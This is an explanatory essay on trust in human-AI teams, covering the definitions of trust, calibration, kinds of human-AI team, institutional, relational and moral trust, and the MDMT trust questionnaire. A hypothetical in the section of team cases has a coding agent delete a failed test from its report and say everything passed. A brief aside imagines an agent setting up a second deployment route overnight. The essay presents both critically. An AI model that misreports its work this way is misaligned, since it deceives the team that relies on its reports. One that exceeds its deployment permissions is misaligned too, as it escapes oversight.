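# Institutional, relational and moral trust in teams of people and AI agents

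## What trust means, and when an AI agent counts as a team member

Researchers who study trust in human-AI teams ask how people come to depend on the AI agents they share work with, and whether they are right to do so. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out the many steps of a task, such as opening files, running commands or sending messages. The researchers come from organisational psychology, human-computer interaction, and the branch of computer science that builds systems of many interacting programs. Drawing on three workshops from 2023 and 2024, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) reported in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that these communities often do not communicate, and that psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists understand even the word "trust" very differently. The word therefore needs some care before one can ask whether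 people trust an agent because of the organisation and rules behind it, because of their own history with it, or because they believe it will act honestly.

Suppose a software team has four people: a lead, two developers, and an operations engineer who keeps the live service running. They work with an AI agent that writes and tests code and, when the lead gives permission, deploys it to customers. The agent's mistakes can hurt everyone on the team, but in different ways. A developer who builds on the agent's code inherits its mistakes. If the code causes an outage at night, the operations engineer is woken to fix it, and the lead has to explain what happened.

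### Three definitions of trust

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control it. The first party is called the trustor and the second the trustee. The clause about monitoring matters because oversight can reduce vulnerability. A lead who lets an agent deploy overnight while she sleeps is trusting it, but if she reads every command before it runs and can stop it, she is hardly vulnerable to what it does.

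Rousseau and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, looked for common ground on trust between psychology, sociology, economics and the study of organisations. They defined trust as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because of "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". They found that the disciplines agree on two conditions for trust, perceived risk and interdependence. Engineers came to the subject through autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

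All three definitions require a trustor, a trustee, something the trustor could lose, and some uncertainty about what the trustee will do. Tielman and colleagues point out that without that uncertainty, a person can act on what they know and does not need trust.

The definitions differ on what can be a trustee. Mayer and colleagues limit trustees to identifiable parties that the trustor perceives as acting with a will of their own. On their account, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See have no such requirement. An AI agent can probably meet even the stricter requirement, because it concerns the trustor's perception. If a developer sees the agent as choosing what to do next, the agent meets it, whether or not it has a will.

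A smaller disagreement is about whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Lee and See use a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They classify trust as an attitude because a person's intentions and behaviour also depend on workload and self-confidence. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. For most purposes the difference is slight, and Mayer's and Rousseau's wording can be combined to define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on positive expectations of what it will do. Lee and See, Mayer and Rousseau all distinguish trust from the act that follows from it.

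### Reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on what another party does or says, with or without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe the step from trust to reliance as a comparison. The trustor weighs their trust (*T*) against the risk they perceive in the situation (*R*), and takes the risk only if *T* > *R*. *R* excludes the trustor's view of the particular trustee, which *T* already covers. So with the same level of trust in the agent, the lead can let it change the wording of a help page but not let it near the payment system. The inequality only illustrates the reasoning, because trust and risk have no common unit.

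People also rely on what they distrust. Suppose the operations engineer thinks the agent's deployment scripts are careless. One night there is an open security hole, he doesn't know how to deploy by hand, and the colleague who does is on a plane. He runs the agent's script because it is the only way to close the hole before morning, not because he trusts it. Mayer and colleagues name the lack of alternatives as one reason people cooperate without trust. Another is an outside control that would punish the other party for deceit. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A log of who used the agent, and how often, is therefore weak evidence of who trusts it.

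Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the trustee that would make trusting it correct. Suppose the agent's database changes have been right for six months, but one developer still rewrites each of them by hand because a different tool at his last job once wiped a table. The agent is reliable at this task, but he distrusts it. A new colleague with no opinion yet neither trusts nor distrusts it. Tielman and colleagues use "distrust" only for someone who refuses to be vulnerable because they believe the other party may act against their interests, and distinguish it from the mere absence of trust.

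Predictable behaviour is not enough for trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict how he will react to bad news, so they don't bring it to him.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Trust also depends on what the trustor sees in the other party. Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier theories, which listed between one and ten factors, and reduced these factors to three perceived qualities.

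Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence within a particular domain. It does not automatically carry over to other domains, so a statement of trust is incomplete until it specifies what the party is trusted to do. A firm may trust a gifted analyst with the figures but not with a call to its most important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. The standard case is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A party devoted to profit at any cost keeps to a principle, but only a trustor who accepts that principle would credit the party with integrity.

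Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and Mayer and colleagues use the example of a mentor to show how trust fails when one is missing. If a manager is highly able and known to be honest but has no particular attachment to an employee, the employee might not confess a mistake to her, because she might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor who does not understand the company's politics might tell the wrong person about the mistake and do real damage. Mayer and colleagues leave open how far one quality can fall before the others no longer make up for it.

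Mayer and colleagues also describe how trust develops over time. A trustor who has no evidence yet relies on their general readiness to trust, which varies from person to person. Integrity matters most early on, because the trustor can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence builds up only through dealings with the trustee. The trustor then revises their view of all three qualities after each outcome. These are theoretical propositions, which Mayer and colleagues derived from earlier work on trust between people and offered for others to test.

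Ability is easy to apply to software. Benevolence and integrity are harder, because they seem to require a trustee that can want something or hold to a principle, and whether an AI agent can do either is disputed. Tielman and colleagues observe that many studies of automation avoided this problem by looking only at whether the system could do the job. They add that benevolence depends partly on shared values, so the same trustee, whether a person or a machine, may be more trustworthy for one trustor than for another. An engineer would then be unable to establish a system's trustworthiness from test results alone.

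### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the trustee's trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Above the line is over-trust, where people trust the system beyond what it can do, which leads to misuse. In their example, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Below the line is under-trust, which they call distrust. It leads to disuse, as in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Raising trust therefore helps only people who start below the line.

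A person's trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in a particular case, so Lee and See add two more terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the system as a whole. A developer who just thinks an agent is "pretty good" shows neither, while one who accepts its unit tests, reads its database code line by line and keeps it away from the login system shows both, provided that her distinctions match the agent's real strengths. Checking whether they match is difficult, and Tielman and colleagues consider it an open question how to compare a questionnaire score for trust with any figure for trustworthiness.

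### What makes a group a human-AI team

Tielman and colleagues set three conditions for a human-AI team, which has at least one person and one AI agent. The members work towards a shared goal, each has its own role, and their work is interdependent to some degree. The software team meets all three. If the agent sat in a separate department and sent over finished modules for a different product, it would not share the team's goal. If it only completed the line a developer was already typing, its role would be hard to identify.

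These conditions are loose, and experiments on what are called human-AI teams vary widely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched three databases for papers dated before April 2025 and sorted the experiments with a scheme psychologists had made for all-human teams. They dropped 111 papers that used the term only for the joint performance of people and AI and gave no further details of the set-up. Near the end of the screening, 57 experimental papers were left, and they dropped four of these because the experiments involved no AI, leaving 53 papers with 54 studies.

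Their scheme has several levels of interdependence. Interdependence is sequential when one member must finish before the next can start, reciprocal when two members go back and forth, and intensive when everyone works together as a unit. Roles are either distinct or interchangeable, and either one member or several lead. Five combinations of these features each appeared in at least three studies.

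| Type | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | Sequential | Different | One leader | AI suggests a dog's breed, person decides | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Intensive | Different | Shared | Pilot, photographer and AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Different | One leader | Cooking game in which each controls different steps | 6 |
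| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Interchangeable | Shared | Car-football game with two players on a side | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | Intensive | Interchangeable | Shared | Quiz in which people and AI agree on an answer | 3 |

Hughes and Habli conclude that a finding about one type may not hold for another. An AI assistant and a partner in a football game have almost nothing in common as team members, so a lesson about sharing leadership in the game is of little use for understanding the assistant. Their classification has weaknesses, since one of the two researchers did all the coding and the search missed work under related names such as "human-autonomy teaming". But the main finding, that one label covers very different arrangements, does not depend on the exact boundaries between types.

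### Tool or teammate

Some of these arrangements look like teams in name only, and researchers disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word for software at all.

Tielman and colleagues describe AI agents as team members because they see AI as moving from a simple tool to something more autonomous that people have to coordinate with. In one of their examples, an agent needs help with a task and can ask either of two people, one busy and far away, the other nearby and idle. To choose well, the agent has to estimate what each person can and will do. A tool such as a hammer doesn't need to make this estimate, so a designer who thinks of the agent as a tool may never provide for it.

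Hughes and Habli are more doubtful. In the AI-assistant type, their largest group, the human could do the whole task alone and always makes the final decision, so they find it hard to say how the AI is more than a tool. Definitions of human-AI teams often require that people perceive the AI as a teammate, but it is unclear how to measure this reliably. The definitions come from work on human teams and so ascribe human characteristics to a computer. Hughes and Habli remark that, with a generous enough reading, one could find interdependence in a car or a calculator. Requiring unique capabilities and the perception of the AI as a teammate would exclude 25 of the 54 studies. They want a clear definition because safety analysis, regulation and the allocation of legal liability all depend on it.

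Their objection is strong against any definition that rests on perception. It is weaker against one based on how the work is organised, which an outsider can check without asking how anybody feels. Under this narrower definition, an AI teammate is an agent that has its own role in a team, and its work and the human members' work depend on each other. This includes the coding agent, whether or not it has loyalties or deserves any, but excludes the calculator, which has no role.

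Hughes and Habli also offer a checklist for describing such teams, and some of its items have more than one answer for the software team. Interdependence is reciprocal while the agent and a developer pass drafts and comments back and forth, but it becomes sequential at deployment, because the agent has to wait for the lead. The developers could write the agent's code themselves, so those roles are interchangeable, but only the lead can give permission. The team has one leader and exists for the long term. It fits none of the five types, since both types with three or more members have shared leadership. Most of the experiments also used much smaller teams: 34 of the papers paired one person with one AI, and only six put more than three people with one AI. Games were the most common setting. Anyone applying the results to a team like this one first has to check what the participants were doing,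 and with whom.

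## How the three forms of trust differ

Everyone on a software team may agree to let a coding agent deploy a change, but for different reasons. The lead agrees because an independent firm has audited the company that sells the agent. One developer agrees because the agent has handled his changes well for months. The operations engineer agrees because he believes the agent would report a problem even if nobody checked. The lead's trust is institutional, the developer's is relational and the engineer's is moral. The difference matters mainly when something goes wrong, because news that destroys one person's trust may leave another's intact.

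### Where the three forms come from

The concepts of institutional and relational trust come from management research. Rousseau and colleagues distinguished four types of trust: deterrence-based, calculus-based, relational and institution-based. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, compared this typology with two others. They point out that Rousseau's version introduced a journal special issue and organised its articles, so it was never meant as a full theory of how trust develops.

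Deterrence-based trust, from an older model by Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin (1992), exists when the other party would lose more by breaking their word, through retaliation or the end of the relationship, than they would gain. Calculus-based trust is broader. It is typical of economic exchange, and the trustor also weighs credible information about the other party's intentions or competence. Relational trust grows out of repeated dealings, so the trustor's information comes from inside the relationship, and emotion plays a part. For institutional trust, Lewicki and colleagues give the example of a stockbroker, whom a client trusts partly because securities laws tightly restrict what brokers can do. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how autonomous systems can give their users grounds for trust, reports that the management scholars McKnight and Chervany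 defined institution-based trust similarly, as the belief that regulations are in place that favour success.

Institutional trust in an AI agent combines Rousseau's institution-based type with the part of deterrence that courts, regulators and employers supply. Relational trust has the same meaning here as in Rousseau, but other writers use the word more loosely. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) describes a social dimension of trust that depends on reputation and gossip. A developer who knows an agent only through a friend's praise has no history with it, so he does not have relational trust in Rousseau's sense.

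The concept of moral trust comes from research on robots. Wood (2026) recounts in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman (2021) divided trust into two broad parts, performance trust, which is the expectation that a party is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which is the expectation that it is sincere and ethical. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers also treat the trustor's inability to monitor the trustee as essential to trust. This condition is especially relevant to honesty, because a developer who checks everything has little need to believe the agent's reports.

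The division into institutional, relational and moral trust combines distinctions from separate literatures and is not an established scale. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) instead sorts trust in AI into dispositional, rational, affinitive and procedural trust. Procedural trust, which concerns the regulations and procedures a developer follows, is close to institutional trust. Dispositional trust, a person's baseline tendency to trust, has no counterpart among the three forms. According to an earlier overview cited in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), researchers still need to define the many types of trust more precisely and tell them apart.

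There are many lists of the forms of trust, so it helps to ask what a given one is for. Bigley and Pearce (1998), in *Straining for Shared Meaning in Organization Science*, sorted theories of trust by the problem each is meant to solve. The software team's practical problem is to know what their trust depends on, so that they notice when the reason for it has gone.

### Three questions for telling them apart

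The three forms differ in what the trust is based on, whom the trustor would blame after a failure, and what evidence would end the trust. The entries in the table follow from the definitions, not from experiments. The table also includes performance trust for contrast.

| Question | Institutional trust | Relational trust | Moral trust | Performance trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it rest on? | Audits, rules, roles and sanctions behind the agent | The trustor's own history of dealing with the agent | The belief that the agent is honest and acts rightly, even unchecked | The belief that the agent can do the task and does it consistently |
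| Whom would the trustor blame? | The vendor, the auditor, or the manager who approved the agent | The agent, or themselves for misreading it | The agent as a wrongdoer, or the people who shaped its conduct | The agent as a faulty product, or whoever gave it too hard a task |
| What would end it? | A forged audit, or a broken rule that nobody punishes | Experiences that no longer fit the familiar pattern | Evidence of deceit, even if the work was good | Repeated errors in the task |

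Institutional trust can survive a broken rule if a sanction follows. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), which applies the sociology of institutions to public trust in AI, argues that an institution's norms lose their legitimacy when people break them and go unpunished. If a regulator discovers that a vendor concealed a security flaw, fines the vendor and forces a correction, the lead has some reason to think the rules work.

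Relational and performance trust are easy to confuse because a good record supports both. But a person can base performance trust on a published test score on the first day, before they have any history with the agent. Through a shared history, the person also learns more than how well the agent performs, such as when it asks for permission and how it responds to correction.

Such a history can include known weaknesses. Lewicki and Bunker argued in the 1990s that getting to know someone builds trust even when it reveals a fault. If a friend who says seven o'clock always comes at half past, you can plan for it. Similarly, a developer may learn that the agent always underestimates how long a database change will take, and double its figure. Mayer and colleagues would disagree, since they hold that being predictable doesn't make a party trustworthy. The two positions are compatible if we specify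 the task, because the developer has good reason to trust the agent to make the change but no reason to trust its estimates.

The answers about blame are the least certain, particularly for moral trust. In *Position Paper*, an overview of trust and teamwork, Pollick, Bailey and colleagues (2025) report that people lose more trust after an error by an automated system than after one by a person, apparently because they expect machines to perform consistently. But people may react more strongly to ethical violations by a human than by a machine, which Pollick and colleagues connect with the perception that AI has fewer intentions of its own. Someone who shares that perception may blame an agent's dishonesty on the company that trained it, or may not see the behaviour as dishonest.

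### Three cases from the software team

Suppose the team replaces its agent with a new one. The vendor has passed a thorough independent audit, carries insurance against damage, and has signed a contract that makes it liable for outages, but nobody on the team has worked with the agent. The lead has good grounds for institutional trust and none for relational trust. She might let the agent deploy small changes in the first week, since the audit covers security and the contract covers losses. The developers don't yet know which of its habits to watch for. If the audit turns out to be a forgery, the lead has almost nothing left to rely on, because she has no experience with the agent herself.

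Suppose a team has used its agent for two years when a newspaper reveals that the vendor bribed its auditor. The agent's work hasn't changed. The developer who trusted it because of those two years still has his reason, but the lead who trusted it because of the audit has lost hers. They may argue about whether to keep the agent, and each may think the other unreasonable. The right decision depends on what each kind of evidence covered. Two years of working together can show that the agent writes sound code, because the developers saw the code and its effects. They can't show whether the vendor secretly stored customer data on its own servers, which the audit was supposed to check. The developer can still trust the agent to write code, but his experience gives him no grounds to trust it with customer data.

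People often both trust and distrust the same person. Lewicki and colleagues describe a study of Italian political journalists who cultivated politicians' trust because they needed information from them, but verified what the politicians told them before printing it. The team could similarly continue to accept the agent's code but deny it access to customer data.

In the last case, the agent is highly capable. It writes a new payment feature and runs 200 tests, of which one fails. It deletes the failed test from its report and says that everything passed. The feature then works without trouble, because the failed test covered a situation that never arises. The team has hardly any reason to lower its performance trust, but it does have reason to lower its moral trust, because the agent gave a false account of its own work. Relational trust also suffers, since the team's good history with the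 agent was based partly on the agent's own reports. The developers now have to ask how many earlier reports left something out. They would have less reason to worry about this with an honest agent that failed ten tests and listed them all.

Wood makes a similar point with a military example. An AI system may reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them without considering whether civilians are nearby. A second system may strike less reliably because its designers built in safeguards that restrain it. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which is more trustworthy, because that puts two different qualities on a single scale. Trustworthiness also depends on the trustor's purpose. A peacekeeping force may find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while an army fighting another army trusts the same drone. Wood's example supports separating moral trust from performance trust, but it does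 not require an AI system to have a conscience, because the relevant moral difference is in what the designers made each system consider.

### How Malle and Ullman measured trust

These cases show that moral and performance trust are separable in principle. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) gives the most direct evidence on whether people separate them when they judge a machine. Malle and Ullman (2023) describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* how they built this questionnaire from the words people use about trust.

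Malle and Ullman began with 62 words and phrases from the scientific literature and a thesaurus, such as "skilled", "reliable" and "honest". Participants placed each one on a scale from capacity trust (trust that an agent can complete a task) to personal trust (trust that it will not put you at risk). Principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds which items rise and fall together, pointed to four groups of words (capable, reliable, ethical and sincere) instead of the two that Malle and Ullman had expected.

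They then checked this by asking new participants to sort 32 trust words and five unrelated words into five bins, one for each of the four qualities and one for anything else. For the words that fitted each bin best, between 51% and 88% of participants agreed on where they belonged. The first version of the questionnaire followed, with four words for each quality. Following the instructions in *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), respondents rate how well each word describes an agent, from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"), or mark it "Does Not Fit". The last option lets them avoid giving a meaningless score for, say, the sincerity of a simple machine.

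The sorting task had one weakness, since the researchers had named the bins in advance. For his dissertation, Ullman gave 92 people 41 terms, now including words for kindness, and let them make between two and six bins without labels. Although fewer bins would have meant less work, 74% of participants made four or more. When they named their bins afterwards, the most common names were "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). Malle and Ullman therefore added benevolence as a fifth quality, and renamed two of the others. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), a study that used the second version with a small humanoid robot, lists its 20 items:

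| Part of trust | Quality | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested the first version by asking people to judge particular robots instead of sorting words, though the robots were only described in short texts. They recruited 798 people online and analysed the answers of 759. Each person read about a robot at work in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, and rated it. They then read that its behaviour had changed for better or worse in one of the four qualities, and rated it again.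 For example, an airport robot that chose travellers for body searches at first followed most of the airport's procedures, but a month later it disregarded them.

The ratings fell into two groups. Scores for reliable and capable moved together, as did scores for ethical and sincere, whichever quality the text had changed. A principal components analysis of the changes in ratings also found two components, which matched performance and moral trust exactly. Participants did not reliably separate the four finer qualities, perhaps partly because two of the changes to the text were too weak. Ratings barely moved when people were told that the robot no longer gave its real reasons, or that it now needed prompting from a supervisor. Ullman and Malle also found the two broad groups noticeably similar, and claimed only partial support for the idea that trust has several dimensions.

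Later data are consistent with this. Malle and Ullman report that scores for the separate qualities often correlate above 0.5, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step, and that principal components analysis usually finds only two groups. They suggest that people may have a finer set of concepts for trust than they use to judge a particular agent, but they also warn that this method tends to lump related items together. In the last study of Ullman's dissertation, which covered both robots and people, information about kindness affected ratings of benevolence more than it affected the other ratings.

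There is less evidence from people who dealt with an actual machine. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), visitors to a Danish laboratory interacted with a 32-centimetre-tall humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. After the robot violated their trust, their moral trust fell significantly from its first measurement (p = 0.003), while their performance trust did not show a statistically significant change (p = 0.07). We would expect this if moral trust and performance trust are separate. But technical problems had reduced the sample from 24 people to 14, too few to conclude that performance trust stayed the same.

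Critics of the measure focus on this gap. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that Malle and Ullman validated it using written descriptions shown online, so it may not work reliably when people interact with robots. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot research, notes in its entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) that the original publication reported no validity test.

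Many people also decline to make moral judgments about machines. Malle and Ullman found that simpler robots regularly receive more "Does Not Fit" answers, especially on the moral items. An agent that writes reports in fluent English may receive fewer, but these studies did not test one. The evidence supports a rough separation between performance and moral trust, but it is weak for finer distinctions. It does not address institutional or relational trust, because none of the items concerns the vendor, the law or the respondent's own history with the agent.

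### Do the forms reduce to beliefs about ability and integrity?

A sceptic could say that the three-way division adds nothing to Mayer's model. After an audit, the lead has reason to believe that the agent is able and its maker honest. Months of shared work give the developer similar beliefs, and moral trust is just belief in the agent's integrity. There would then be one kind of trust, based on beliefs about the trustee, and the three forms would differ only in where people got their information. Robbins (2016), in *What is Trust?*, defends a view of this type, that trust is fundamentally "reductive, relational, and belief-based". A literature review cited by Pollick and colleagues adds some empirical support. It found Mayer's three qualities in research on trust in people and in research on trust in automation, often under different names.

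Moral trust consists mostly of beliefs about the trustee's integrity and benevolence. It differs from performance trust in what the trustor believes, whereas institutional and relational trust differ from each other in where the belief came from. The forms can therefore overlap. If a regulator checks agents for honesty and publishes the results, a developer may trust an agent to be honest because of those results, and this trust is both moral and institutional.

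The origin of a belief still matters because it determines which new information should change it. Suppose the lead and the developer give the agent identical scores for ability and integrity, then learn the next day that the audit was forged. The lead should revise her scores, but the developer has much less reason to. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the scores alone, so a manager who wants to know how a scandal would affect the team's trust has to ask what that trust is based on.

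It is less clear whether questionnaire answers separate the grounds of trust. The best evidence concerns trust between people. Lewicki and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Lewicki and Stevenson of three types: trust from calculation, trust from knowledge of the other person, and trust from identification with them. Respondents answered questions about several relationships, including those with the person they trusted most and a professional contact. The three types were statistically distinct but correlated fairly strongly, which suggested they were parts of something larger. Trust from calculation was strongest for the professional contact, and trust from identification was strongest for the most trusted person. The results for trust from knowledge were inconsistent.

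Three later studies by McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi (2006) also had mixed results. The calculation type was not consistent across relationships, and the researchers dropped it. The knowledge and identification types were consistent, as was a type based on emotion, and these three predicted different outcomes in a study that followed people over time. These results give some support to relational trust as something people can report on, and less to the types that depend on costs and sanctions. None of these studies tested institutional, relational and moral trust together, or covered AI.

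### Does institutional trust have a different object?

The other objection accepts that the forms differ but denies that institutional trust is trust in the agent. When the lead says she trusts the agent because of the audit, she may instead be trusting the auditor and the vendor. *The Sanction of Authority* takes a similar position on the general public. Most people meet AI everywhere and cannot form trust in specific systems, so the paper proposes that they trust "AI-as-an-institution", the system of rules and enforcement resources that leads organisations to build sufficiently trustworthy AI and use it responsibly. Experts may trust individual AIs, but that is a relationship with a different trustee.

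A good way to identify the trustee is to ask whose actions the trustor is vulnerable to. In the stockbroker example, the broker makes the trades and could lose the client's money, so the client is trusting the broker. The law gives the client a reason to expect good conduct. Similarly, when the lead lets the agent deploy overnight, its commands could bring down the service, so she is trusting the agent, and the audit is her reason. McKnight and Chervany's definition fits this reading, because a belief about regulations can support a person's willingness to depend on someone else.

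The comparison with the broker is limited, because a broker behaves partly for fear of losing his licence, whereas a fine or lawsuit over an agent falls on its vendor. The penalty makes the agent safer only if the vendor responds by changing how the agent behaves. The lead therefore has to trust the vendor as well, and her trust in the agent is justified only to the extent that the vendor's incentives affect the agent's conduct. When she sends customer records to the vendor's servers, she is directly vulnerable to the vendor, and the objection is correct about that part of her trust. It is also correct about a person who believes that the authorities have AI under control but has never used the agent, since that person does not yet depend on any particular agent.

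## Institutional trust: relying on the organisations and rules behind the agent

When a team lead lets an unfamiliar agent deploy code because its vendor passed an audit and signed a liability contract, all her reasons for trusting it lie outside the agent. In 1986 the sociologist Lynne Zucker described this kind of trust between people as institution-based, meaning that it comes from formal structures such as regulations and professional licences. She distinguished it from process-based trust, which grows out of past dealings, and characteristics-based trust, which grows out of similarity, such as a shared family background. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, including Zucker, 2017) applies the three forms to relations between companies and proposes that different degrees of uncertainty call for different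 forms. A team has no past dealings with a new agent and hardly any background in common with it, so at first the team may have only institutions to rely on.

### Structural assurance and situational normality

In *The Meanings of Trust*, McKnight and Chervany compared how 60 articles and books define trust. They observed that sociologists tend to locate trust in social structures, while some psychologists treat it as a trait of the person who trusts. They call the institutional kind "system trust" and divide it into two parts. Structural assurance is the belief that safeguards such as regulations, guarantees and contracts are in place. Situational normality is the belief that things look as they should, with everyone in their usual role.

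The vendor's liability contract gives the software team structural assurance. The situation also looks normal if the agent works in the same code repository as everyone else, asks for a review before it merges a change, and writes the usual notes. If the agent set up a second way to deploy code one night, the contract would still apply, but the engineer on duty would have good reason to worry.

McKnight and Chervany compare structural assurance to a safety net, and say that normality makes people feel secure by reducing their uncertainty. Normality seems the weaker reason to trust an AI agent, because an agent that writes well can produce a tidy, correctly formatted note for a bad change.

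On this account, institutional trust is a belief about the structures, not the structures themselves. A company can therefore have an excellent AI policy that creates no trust because nobody has read it, and people can trust an agent because of a safeguard that doesn't work. McKnight and Chervany give an example about the space shuttle *Challenger* from a 1988 study by Starbuck and Milliken. The day before the disastrous launch in 1986, a NASA manager named Mulloy objected to using cold weather as a launch criterion, pointing out that the existing criteria had always worked. After 24 successful launches, people had come to see those criteria as an assurance that the next launch would succeed. But the successes were evidence only that the criteria worked under similar conditions. Likewise, if an approval procedure for AI agents has never let a serious fault through but every change so far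 has been small, its record is evidence only that it works for small changes.

Safeguards can also support trust in two different ways. A liability clause makes an outage less expensive for the customer but doesn't change the agent. An audit gives the customer information about the agent. In Mayer's comparison of trust (*T*) with perceived risk (*R*), the clause lowers *R* and a good audit result raises *T*. The lead may decide to let the agent deploy in either case. McKnight and Chervany hold that system trust makes people more willing to depend on another party without improving their beliefs about that party. This is true of the clause but, I think, not of the audit.

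The difference matters because the people harmed are often not the ones compensated. If the agent causes an outage, the vendor pays the company, but the operations engineer still has to get up at three in the morning to fix it, so he has reason to care much more about the audit than about the compensation clause.

McKnight and Chervany also distinguish strictly between trust and control. They argue that a supervisor who watches an employee through a video camera depends on the camera and so does not trust the employee. They conclude that deterrence-based trust, which relies on sanctions and rewards, is not trust. This conclusion fits poorly with their own list of structural assurances, since regulations and contracts often work through the threat of a penalty.

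One way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish safeguards that prevent harm, which tend to replace trust, from those that only compensate for it, which can support trust. If software blocks every deployment until the lead has approved it, she is hardly vulnerable to the agent and needs little trust in it. If a contract entitles her company to compensation for an outage, the outage can still happen, and she has accepted that risk.

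### Swift trust, and whether an AI agent has a role

Researchers have found high trust at first meetings, including in temporary project teams and in teams whose members communicate only online, so trust doesn't depend only on experience. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer named this early trust "swift trust" in 1996, and McKnight, Cummings and Chervany proposed a model in 1998 to explain why trust between new colleagues can start high.

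Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust in Face-to-Face and Virtual Team Members*, describe swift trust as something people import from elsewhere. People may rely on a colleague's role, assuming for example that an accountant must be good with numbers, or on the organisation's rules. Both of these are forms of institutional trust. People may also rely on a recommendation from someone they already trust, on their own general readiness to trust, or on the category they put the colleague in, which is closer to stereotyping.

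Robert and colleagues tested part of this account with 203 business students, who read about a fictional student project. The participants first looked at optical illusions and took what they believed was a test of perceptual style. The researchers told all of them that they were "grounding-oriented", regardless of their answers. The participants then read about three team members, Tom, Jane and Peter, learned that only Tom shared their style, and rated how much they trusted each one. Next they read a transcript of the three at work, set either in meetings or over e-mail, with the same wording in both versions. Jane kept her promises but made errors, Peter was skilled but late and unconcerned about the team, and Tom was kind but achieved little. The participants then rated all three again.

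Before the participants had seen how their team members behaved, their trust depended mainly on their own disposition and on the category they had put those members in. Afterwards, it depended mainly on how they judged each member's ability, integrity and benevolence. Communicating by e-mail also made the project seem riskier, which made people less willing to act on trust.

The experiment supports the idea that swift trust gives way to trust from experience, but it has limits as evidence about AI agents. Nobody worked together, all the characters were human, and the researchers did not test the institutional sources of trust, roles and rules. The experiment does show how little people may need to start trusting, since a made-up perceptual style is no reason to rely on someone's work. Robert and colleagues describe first impressions as fragile and often wildly inaccurate. They also argue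 that these impressions affect how people interpret later behaviour, because people give more weight to information that confirms their first impressions.

Whether an agent can benefit from role-based trust depends on what a role is. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that labels such as "assistant", "adviser" or "manager" may give the same technology a different position in a group. They separate this perceived status from formal authority, which an organisation confers through its procedures. A system can have formal authority without any human-like understanding of its role. For example, if a company's rules require a testing agent to pass every change before it goes live, the agent can block the developers' work.

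Labels can also create expectations unrelated to the work. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cui and Yasseri in which teams worked under a manager presented as human or AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. Participants who did not receive an award judged the female AI managers particularly harshly.

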